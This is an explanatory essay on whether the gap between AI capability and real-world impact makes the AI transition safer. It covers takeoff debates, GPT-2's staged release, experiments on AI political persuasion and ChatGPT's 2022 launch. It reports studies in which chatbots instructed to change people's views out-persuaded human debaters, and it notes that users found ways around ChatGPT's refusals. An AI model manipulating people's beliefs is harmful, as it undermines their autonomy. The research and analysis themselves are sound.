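# Whether a gap between AI capability and its impact makes the AI transition safer or more dangerous

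## The gap between AI capability and impact, and the two claims about it

The capability–impact gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and the effect they have on the world. Two delays contribute to it. Developers often use their best models internally before the public can, and people and organisations then take more time to fit the public models into ordinary work. Researchers, companies and policymakers disagree about whether these delays make the transition to more powerful AI safer or more dangerous. Some argue that the delays give governments, society and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) time to prepare. Others argue that unused capability builds up during the delays and may come into use suddenly, that the people who must respond to it cannot see it, and that developers get less feedback.

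### From capability to impact

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when somebody sets it up competently and gives it the tools it needs. Suppose a developer trains a language model that can search a database of court decisions and draft a sound legal memorandum. The capability now exists, but legal services have not yet changed. *Deployment* is putting the model to use. It may start with internal deployment, when the developer's own lawyers try the model on contracts, and continue with public deployment, when outsiders can buy access or a legal publisher can build a research tool on it. *Diffusion*, also called adoption, is the spread of the tool into the ordinary work of law firms, as partners decide to trust it, firms rewrite their checking procedures, and junior lawyers learn where it goes wrong. *Impact* is the resulting change in the world, such as cheaper advice, fewer posts for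 trainees, or invented citations in court filings.

AI can also have an impact without being widely adopted. One person can overwhelm a court by using the same model to file thousands of frivolous claims, even before any law firm has bought it.

The legal example is based on one in the review journal Jotwell, which explains a framework by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products, and adopting those products, and they expect limits on speed at every stage. In a slide deck with the same title, Narayanan applies the stages to a different case: language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals who make simple apps with it. He adds that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. A high test score is therefore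 evidence of capability but only weak evidence of impact.

### Two gaps that behave differently

The *internal-public gap* is the difference between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one the public can use. Public evidence about its size is thin, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports two examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. The paper predicts that developers will hold back more in future. A company whose models can do the work of its own researchers may gain more from that work than from selling access, and a company in a race has reason to keep rivals away from its best system. This prediction is based on incentives, and the two examples can't confirm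 it.

Internal models can be less restricted than public ones, as well as newer. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change code or launch training runs. Public release leads to user reports, outside research and press coverage, none of which come from internal use unless the company chooses to disclose something. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide for quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking them independently.

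The *adoption gap* is the difference between what publicly available models can do and what people use them for. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for a similar gap, between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026) measures the gap by occupation, comparing the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with those where Anthropic's usage data show automated use at work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential* gives the shares for computer and mathematical tasks as 94% in theory and 33% in practice. The 33% figure is based on data from Anthropic's own model, Claude, so it misses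 work that people do with other companies' models.

Below, *overhang* has the narrower meaning of existing but unused capability that could come into use faster than developers build new capability. The 61-point difference between 94% and 33% is an adoption gap, but it is an overhang only if something could close it quickly.

A little bookkeeping shows how the gaps fit together. Let I stand for the capability of the best internal model, P for that of the best public model, and U for the capability that people outside the developer actually use. Then

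I − U = (I − P) + (P − U).

The first bracket is the internal-public gap and the second is the adoption gap. When a developer releases its best model, P rises to I while U stays for the moment where it was. The internal-public gap closes that day and the adoption gap grows by the same amount. (Capability is not really a single number, so the equation keeps the accounts straight and measures nothing.)

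An argument about one gap often fails for the other. For example, slow adoption can give regulators time if the model is public, because they can buy access and test it while law firms are still hesitating to use it. With an internal model, the same months may pass without regulators knowing that it exists. Similarly, the argument that delay deprives developers of feedback is strong for a model that only employees use. It is much weaker for a public model that millions of people use for simple tasks, although even then the developer learns little about the hard tasks that nobody has tried.

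### The two claims

The argument that delay makes the transition safer starts from the premise that a capability does serious harm only after people have adopted it and given it access to things that matter. Adoption takes time, during which researchers can find faults in the models, governments can write rules, and organisations can repair the weaknesses that AI would expose. If they do, the world will be better prepared when the capability is widely adopted than it was when the capability first existed. The argument fails if an attacker can cause the harm alone, or if nobody prepares until the harm is visible.

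The argument that delay is dangerous assumes that developers keep improving their models while use lags behind, so unused capability grows. A *trigger* is an event that brings much of this capability into widespread use in a short time. A cheap and convenient new product might be one. People learn to manage a technology largely by using it, so they will be poorly prepared for capabilities they haven't used. If these premises hold, a longer delay means a bigger jump and a less experienced society. The argument fails if unused capability stops growing, if every use of it needs its own slow integration, as the law firms' use did, or if researchers can learn what they need from tests before release.

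Both sides can accept the same facts about how long adoption takes. They disagree about whether people can prepare for a capability before they have experience with it, and about how quickly an unused capability can start to have an impact.

### What "slow takeoff" meant

An earlier debate raised much the same questions, and its vocabulary still causes confusion. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic output. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single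 year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes more than 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval, and it could count as moderate under Bostrom's definition.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a somewhat worse one that will already change the world a great deal. He therefore wrote that slow takeoff means "a larger impact on the world, sooner". In a transcript of comments and chat from Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, called this wording "disingenuous". He objected to "sooner" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to arrive later, so the large impact comes earlier relative to superintelligence but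 later relative to today.

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to transform the economy in 2040 and superintelligence to follow in 2045, while another expects little visible change until superintelligence arrives in 2035. The first forecaster expects a large impact five years before superintelligence, but five years later than the second forecaster does. Christiano's phrase holds if both agree on the date of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky was right that they need not. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon weakly expected a gradual takeoff to reach superintelligence sooner, because people would start using AI to speed up AI development earlier. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and warned that policymakers would take "slow" to mean they had more time.

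Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly about adoption. Yudkowsky blamed most of the lag in deployment on regulation and bureaucracy. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait had little to do with technology. He expected the economy to stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to get past such obstacles. He also argued that a system with 95% of the technology need not have anything like 95% of the effect, just as a nuclear chain reaction behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and of 1.001. Christiano had argued in 2018 that usefulness should rise gradually because developers would be optimising for it all along. In the 2021 chat, though, he granted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. That concession matters more here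 than the argument over wording because it describes an overhang and a trigger, an idea Christiano later applied to ChatGPT. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate two meanings of takeoff speed: how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and how quickly its effect on the world grows. In Christiano's slow takeoff, impact follows fairly close behind capability, so the gap stays small, whereas slow diffusion leaves it large. People who hope for slow takeoff may therefore want nearly the opposite of what people who hope for slow adoption want. Smooth progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports the researcher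 Tom Davidson's prediction that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

### A worked illustration

This example uses made-up numbers only to show what the disagreement depends on. Four units of capability come into use over four years, either one at the start of each year or all together at the start of the fourth. Suppose the damage from each arrival grows with the square of its size, because several new problems at once overwhelm people who could have coped with each alone. Alternatively, suppose damage depends on how long people are exposed, with each unit doing one point of damage for every year in use.

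| | Damage from the size of jumps | Damage from exposure, to the end of year four |
|---|---|---|
| One unit a year | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 |
| Four units in year four | 4² = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

Gradual arrival causes a quarter as much damage as late arrival in the first column, but two and a half times as much in the second. Real harms mix the two kinds of damage. If a point of jump damage has weight *a* and a point of exposure damage has weight *b*, the gradual path totals 4*a* + 10*b* and the late one 16*a* + 4*b*, so gradual arrival is better only when *b* is less than twice *a*. A sudden wave of cyberattacks looks like jump damage, while a steady rate of fraud looks more like exposure damage.

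Under the squared rule, the size of the stock also matters. If six units pile up, releasing them all at once does 36 points of damage, against 6 for releasing them one at a time. Releasing the stock gradually can prevent this extra damage. When a stock of *n* units comes out in *k* equal steps, with time to recover between them, the damage is *n*²/*k*. Four stored units that spread in four separate steps do 4 points of damage, the same as if they had never been stored. So the protective case can still hold with a large stock, provided that the stock cannot come out quickly.

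Who holds the capability also matters. A developer that keeps a model's parameters private can release its capabilities in stages or withdraw access. Once the developer publishes the parameters, it can do neither, and an attacker can start using the model while hospitals and power companies are still negotiating contracts. Even an unreleased model can have an effect, because the developer may already be using it to build the next one.

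So far the illustration has assumed that nobody uses the delay to prepare. Under the squared rule, preparation must cut the damage of the single jump by three quarters, from 16 to 4, to match gradual arrival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses in AI development, offers a way to think about how long that might take. It models the hazard during a pause as *w*e^(−*mv*), where *w* is the hazard when the pause begins, *v* is the time since then, and *m* reflects how fast research adds protection. If *m* were 0.1 a month, the hazard would fall to a quarter of its starting level after about 14 months, but if *m* were zero it would never fall.

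That formula assumes that development has stopped. If a developer delays only the release, the stock keeps growing, and if the hazard grows with it at a rate *g*, waiting helps only while *m* is larger than *g*. A pause can also start too late. In the model, a pause does not change earlier exposure, so if the hazard has already crossed the limit society set, even very productive research during the pause cannot undo the breach.

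## GPT-2's staged release and the case for gradual public exposure

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, to give people time to study each version before the next arrived. The company later adopted a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive models in small steps and using the lessons of each to make the next one safer. The case for this policy is partly that developers learn from seeing their models in use, and partly that the public may cope better with a strong capability if they first encountered it when it was weak.

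### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published only a much smaller version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

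| Release | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | Writing samples and an account of possible misuse |
| May 2019 | 355 million | A dataset of outputs from all four sizes and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A survey in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
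| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Credibility scores by model size, a detector, and a report of no strong evidence of misuse |

The date of the last release comes from Synced (2019), an AI news site. In its earlier posts, OpenAI listed the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

The staged release informed at least one of OpenAI's decisions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. The largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the second-largest, compared with a 0.65-point increase between the previous two. OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason for releasing the full model.

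Its other findings were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a website checked a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990.

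OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this was also weak reassurance because it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Research partners, some with private access to the full model, ran most of the tests and could have done much of that work without any public release. Members of the public could try the smaller models on sites such as TalktoTransformer.com, but OpenAI's posts on the release don't report any measurement of whether those who did got better at recognising synthetic text.

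By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. A staged release can fail even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the model's parameters) later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

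### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI set out the wider argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without experience was very difficult. It wanted to deploy weaker systems first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would let people and institutions experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were relatively low.

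OpenAI attached two qualifications. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as stronger malicious actors, social disruption and an accelerating unsafe race, outweighed the benefits. It also expected the transition to go quickly in its final stages even if it began slowly. This complicates the case for small steps, because it implies that the steps will get bigger, or closer together, as the systems become more dangerous.

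Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) tied the policy to a view about how AI progresses. If AI jumps suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2, but now saw progress as continuous, with the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, deployment helps safety because developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

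Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account. He said that GPT-2's release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He denied that anyone had based the decision on a belief in sudden AGI. He also feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof onto people worried about a model, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop its release.

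The 2019 documents mostly support him. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified caution by citing the risk of spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. But it did not promise a series of releases, only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review described the "staged release" of May as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. Brundage is credited as an author of that May update, so he knew the reasoning firsthand but also had his own work to defend. On balance, GPT-2's release looks like iterative deployment that OpenAI worked out as it went along.

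A second criticism came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues against building superintelligence under present conditions. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives one author's view rather than the whole institute's, points out that forecasters call progress "continuous" when it follows the trend in past data. Such a trend can be predictable and still extremely fast. In its own document, OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and to make it differ from today's world more than today's world differs from that of the 1500s. Continuity therefore doesn't guarantee time to learn between one system and the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar point to Nolan, saying that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and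 the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from the old ones.

### The inoculation argument

The idea that weak versions of AI could prepare people for strong ones resembles a 1961 theory by the social psychologist William McGuire, who compared resistance to persuasion with vaccination. In his theory, people who meet a weakened argument build defences against the full-strength one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that people need to experience how AI fails, not just learn facts about it.

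Applied to model releases, the argument has several steps. A weak public model shows many people what the capability looks like. They learn to recognise it, so it influences them less. Meanwhile, schools, newspapers and online platforms see the same model at work and change their rules. These lessons last until the next model arrives and still apply to it, so it does less harm than it would have if people had never seen anything like it.

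The steps multiply, so one weak step can undo the others. Let *h* be the harm that the early release does, and *H* the harm that the later model would do to an unprepared public. Let *p* be the share of harm that people can avoid straight after the early exposure, *r* the share of this protection that remains when the later model arrives, and *t* the share that carries over to a stronger system. The early release reduces total harm only if

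*h* < *p* × *r* × *t* × *H*.

If any of *p*, *r* and *t* is zero, the early release only adds harm. (This leaves out the benefits of the model, which could justify a release on their own.)

### What experiments show about protection

The best evidence on *p* for persuasion comes from two experiments with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Participants rated their views on a political topic before and after talking with a chatbot instructed to change those views. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Among the 1,992 people who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, the warning reduced the shift in views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. Among the 1,216 who discussed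 one of fifteen topics with Grok 4.5, it reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance.

Warnings cut persuasion by an average of 48% across topics and experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, so participants do not seem to have protected themselves by dismissing everything a chatbot tells them. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

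However, a warning of a few sentences protected these participants, and anybody can write one before a more persuasive model becomes public. The experiments support preparing people, but they don't show that the public has to use a weak model first.

Research on deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings made or altered with AI, comes closer to testing experience. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five kinds of training or to none, then asked them to sort real images from fake ones. One group read tips about common errors, such as inconsistent lighting, another saw the same tips with example images, and a third practised over several rounds with feedback after each answer. Training improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points.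 But these were designed lessons, and most people who come across a deepfake online get no explanation or feedback.

Inoculation can also reach a large public without a new model. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. It also cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) that found inoculation gave some protection even against arguments the treatment had not covered. This is encouraging for *t*, although facing a new argument is a smaller change than facing a more capable persuader.

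Orchinik and Rand measured views straight after the conversation, so we can't estimate *r* from their 48%. If all the protection lasted and carried over to the stronger model, an early release would be worthwhile on this measure as long as it did no more than 48% of the harm the later model would do to an unprepared public. If only 14% of the protection remained, the limit would fall to about 7%. Nobody has shown that protection fades this fast; the 14% is the share of AI's persuasive effect that remained in a different study, which followed people for up to ten months.

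### How persuasive AI is now

In that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, without telling participants which kind of partner they had. On British policy questions, AI changed people's views by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. In a separate test with real money, AI raised people's donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

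Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and pace of the debaters' own messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

The experiments are relevant to the inoculation argument because they ran from October 2025 to May 2026, about three years after ChatGPT's release, and the participants were still easy to persuade. Years of public access to chatbots had clearly not made them immune. But they might have been even easier to persuade without that experience, and the study can't rule this out because it has no comparison group of people who had never used a chatbot.

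Coaching the debaters tested another kind of learning from exposure. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and AI stayed about four points ahead. Matching a persuader and resisting one are different skills, so this result is weak evidence about *p*. It does suggest that we can't rely on human advocates to catch up and counter AI's arguments, even after they study the system much more closely than ordinary users do.

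The effects of a single conversation mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The lasting influence of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it. If so, the damage from persuasion builds up with exposure, and the harm of an early release, *h*, grows with every month a model is in wide use.

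### Habituation

If protection fades, developers could show a warning in every conversation, but people may stop noticing a message they see every day. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, cites 2016 work by Anderson and colleagues on how the brain habituates to security warnings. The wording probably matters too. Orchinik and Rand's warning that the model might be trying to persuade people reduced its persuasive effect, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Developers could vary their warnings or show them only in political conversations, but somebody running a covert influence campaign would not show any.

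Habituation can affect institutions too. In 2019 some critics dismissed OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and by 2025 OpenAI itself was using the episode as its example of outsized caution. A release small enough to be safe will often cause no visible harm, and people may conclude that the next warning is also false. Supporters of gradual release can fairly reply that people should learn when a danger was small. But it becomes a problem when people apply that lesson to a much stronger model, which is close to what Brundage feared about the burden of proof.

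People can also learn to be too suspicious. Geissler and colleagues describe earlier training that made people better at recognising fakes but worse at recognising real images. Their own training avoided this, so the problem seems to come from how people are taught and may be fixable.

### Racing

Each release also shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI named an accelerating race as a reason to reconsider deployment. More than five groups replicated GPT-2, though, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version. Much of what spurred competitors must have been the announcement and the technical paper, which a staged release does not delay.

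Some competitors copied the caution too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. But the commercial stakes were low at the time, so this restraint is weak evidence about how companies behave when a release can win a large share of the market.

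### From weak systems to strong ones

Practice on weak systems may be poor preparation for strong ones. GPT-2's longer texts often contained non sequiturs or gibberish, so a reader in 2019 could learn to look for them, but that habit would be little help with a fluent later model. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder for software to detect, and that detectors became more accurate and robust when trained on larger models' outputs. A detector for a strong model's text therefore benefits from examples of that text, which the public doesn't have before the model's release.

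Defenders of gradual exposure can answer that general lessons last longer than specific clues. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the one that revealed the chatbot's aim, without mentioning any flaw that a better model would correct. Institutions may also keep some lessons. With GPT-2, OpenAI published a model card, a short document on the model's known issues, and joined work on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body. These procedures do not depend on GPT-2's particular weaknesses, but they do need time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, while GPT-2's stages were about three months apart. Shorter intervals would help people remember what they had learned but leave institutions less time to act on it.

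The argument that earlier releases teach general lessons doesn't work for a system that could cause a catastrophe on its first use. MIRI's response argues that nobody is obliged to run an experiment that may kill everyone in order to learn from the result. It also quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that its alignment techniques, which relied on human supervision, would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI's 2025 statement accepts part of this. It describes lessons from earlier models as "not definitive" for later ones, and says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may test it in secure settings or limit access to trusted users, which would give the public no practice with it.

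## ChatGPT in 2022: existing capability that suddenly came into use

OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It saw the launch as another modest step in its iterative deployment, because developers had been able to use similar models for most of that year. Within about two months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. A new way to access an existing capability had triggered this growth in use.

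### What existed before the launch

OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020 and sold access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers connect a model to their own software. Like GPT-2, GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it could respond to a request with a plausible continuation that didn't answer it well.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in January 2022, narrowed this difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

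The effect was large. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. But that fell to 71% when the researchers put worked examples into GPT-3's prompt, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability and a skilled user could bring it out. Post-training, which is any training after the main run on text, can therefore make an existing capability easier to use as well as add new ones. (Raters' preferences show how useful they found the answers, which is a different thing from the hardest task a model can do.)

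ChatGPT came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022). The company used nearly the same method as for InstructGPT, but added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. To illustrate the difference, OpenAI compared the two models' responses to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, whereas ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506.

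The people who built ChatGPT did not think they had made a much stronger model. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Their colleague Liam Fedus added that the conversational data had "a big positive impact", so the new interface was not the only improvement.

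### How fast use and investment grew

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the software developer Willison (2023). The company's president said ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports an estimate of 100 million users in January, which would make ChatGPT the fastest-growing internet service ever. By then Microsoft had a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and was building the technology into its Office software and its Bing search engine. Willison (2025) puts the number of users at 800 million by November 2025.

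Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that he had expected somebody to build such a product sooner. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he recalls that the model was in the API for about ten months and that OpenAI kept urging developers to make a chat product. A reader's comment below the transcript suggests that nobody did because OpenAI's own rules had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Forbes reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI itself shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and changed its mind in November.

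This was mostly an adoption gap. Outsiders could pay for the models, but the public had hardly tried them. Altman pointed out that GPT-3 had been public for almost three years. ChatGPT still surprised people, which suggests that a release aimed at developers does little to prepare everyone else.

OpenAI's safety review also shows how easily a developer can overlook the effect of wider use. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same unwanted outputs. This comparison leaves out the number of users. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 harms ten people if there are 100,000 users, and 10,000 people if there are 100 million.

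The problems that followed were manageable. Students used ChatGPT to cheat, it invented facts, and users found ways around its refusals. OpenAI then added these workarounds to its training and testing data. Agarwal said the sudden popularity made known faults much more urgent to fix. The launch gave OpenAI feedback that ten months of API access had not, at a time when a sudden jump in use could do only limited damage.

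### Human feedback, the interface or open access

Researchers soon argued about which of the changes had caused the rush. Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, defended that work in early 2023 against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success.

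Christiano thought three other things mattered more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, had made it very easy to access, and people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He expected a version trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. Habryka doubted this because it would have been harder to stop such a version from making controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

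Christiano and Habryka each had some evidence. Days before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI released the API model text-davinci-003. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), it used RLHF, while its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had learned from human demonstrations and highly rated samples. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which he thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. He relied on another user's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not.

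InstructGPT is a more direct comparison because it had human feedback from January 2022 but no free chat page, and it saw no rush of users. This suggests that an easy public interface was necessary, as Christiano argued, but it doesn't show that the interface would have been enough without the feedback. Without it, a chatbot might have gone viral and then lost users by insulting them.

The two also differed about how much the launch had accelerated AI. Habryka estimated that it was equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at large technology companies. Christiano was probably happy to agree on that broad definition, since $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%.

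Christiano and Habryka disagreed more about how much the launch sped up AGI. Christiano guessed that without it, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and that a race between Microsoft and Google could have further effects. Neither figure comes from a worked-out model, and the difference between them depends largely on how much weight one gives to the race.

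### Christiano's case for using up an overhang early

Christiano had a second defence, which would hold even if RLHF did speed up progress. He argued that if researchers avoid techniques that make models useful, people will keep underestimating those models, so progress will be slower for a time, then faster and more abrupt once people realise their mistake. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people's beliefs about language models were so far from reality. The release of GPT-4, he thought, would probably have corrected those beliefs anyway.

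He put rough numbers on this in a later exchange. Suppose AI appears to advance one year faster now. Powerful AI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because investment, computer chips, trained staff and commercial products also take time. Society loses a year early on but gets half a year back later, when progress is slower than it otherwise would have been. If a later year is worth twice as much for safety as a present one, the half-year gained makes up for the year lost.

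Let *s* be the share of lost time that comes back, and *q* the value of a later year compared with a present one. For every year lost now, the net gain, measured in present years, is

*s* × *q* − 1.

Christiano's example has *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 2, which gives zero. Other values change the answer considerably.

| Share of time returned (*s*) | Later year worth the same (*q* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*q* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*q* = 4) | Worth ten times as much (*q* = 10) |
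|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A quarter | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Half | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| Three quarters | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

Christiano thought *q* was high because safety researchers can do more when they have systems that show the failures they are worried about, and because more people work on a risk as it gets closer. He thought most of the safety community's work at the time was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe would be, though he expected the average difference to be smaller.

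But *q* may differ between kinds of preparation. An alignment researcher may learn more in the last year before powerful AI than in any earlier one, while a legislature may achieve less in that year because the companies are richer and racing harder. Habryka feared that regulation would be much harder once both Microsoft and Google were committed to AI. *q* could therefore be below one for lawmaking, in which case recovering only part of the lost time would always leave society worse off.

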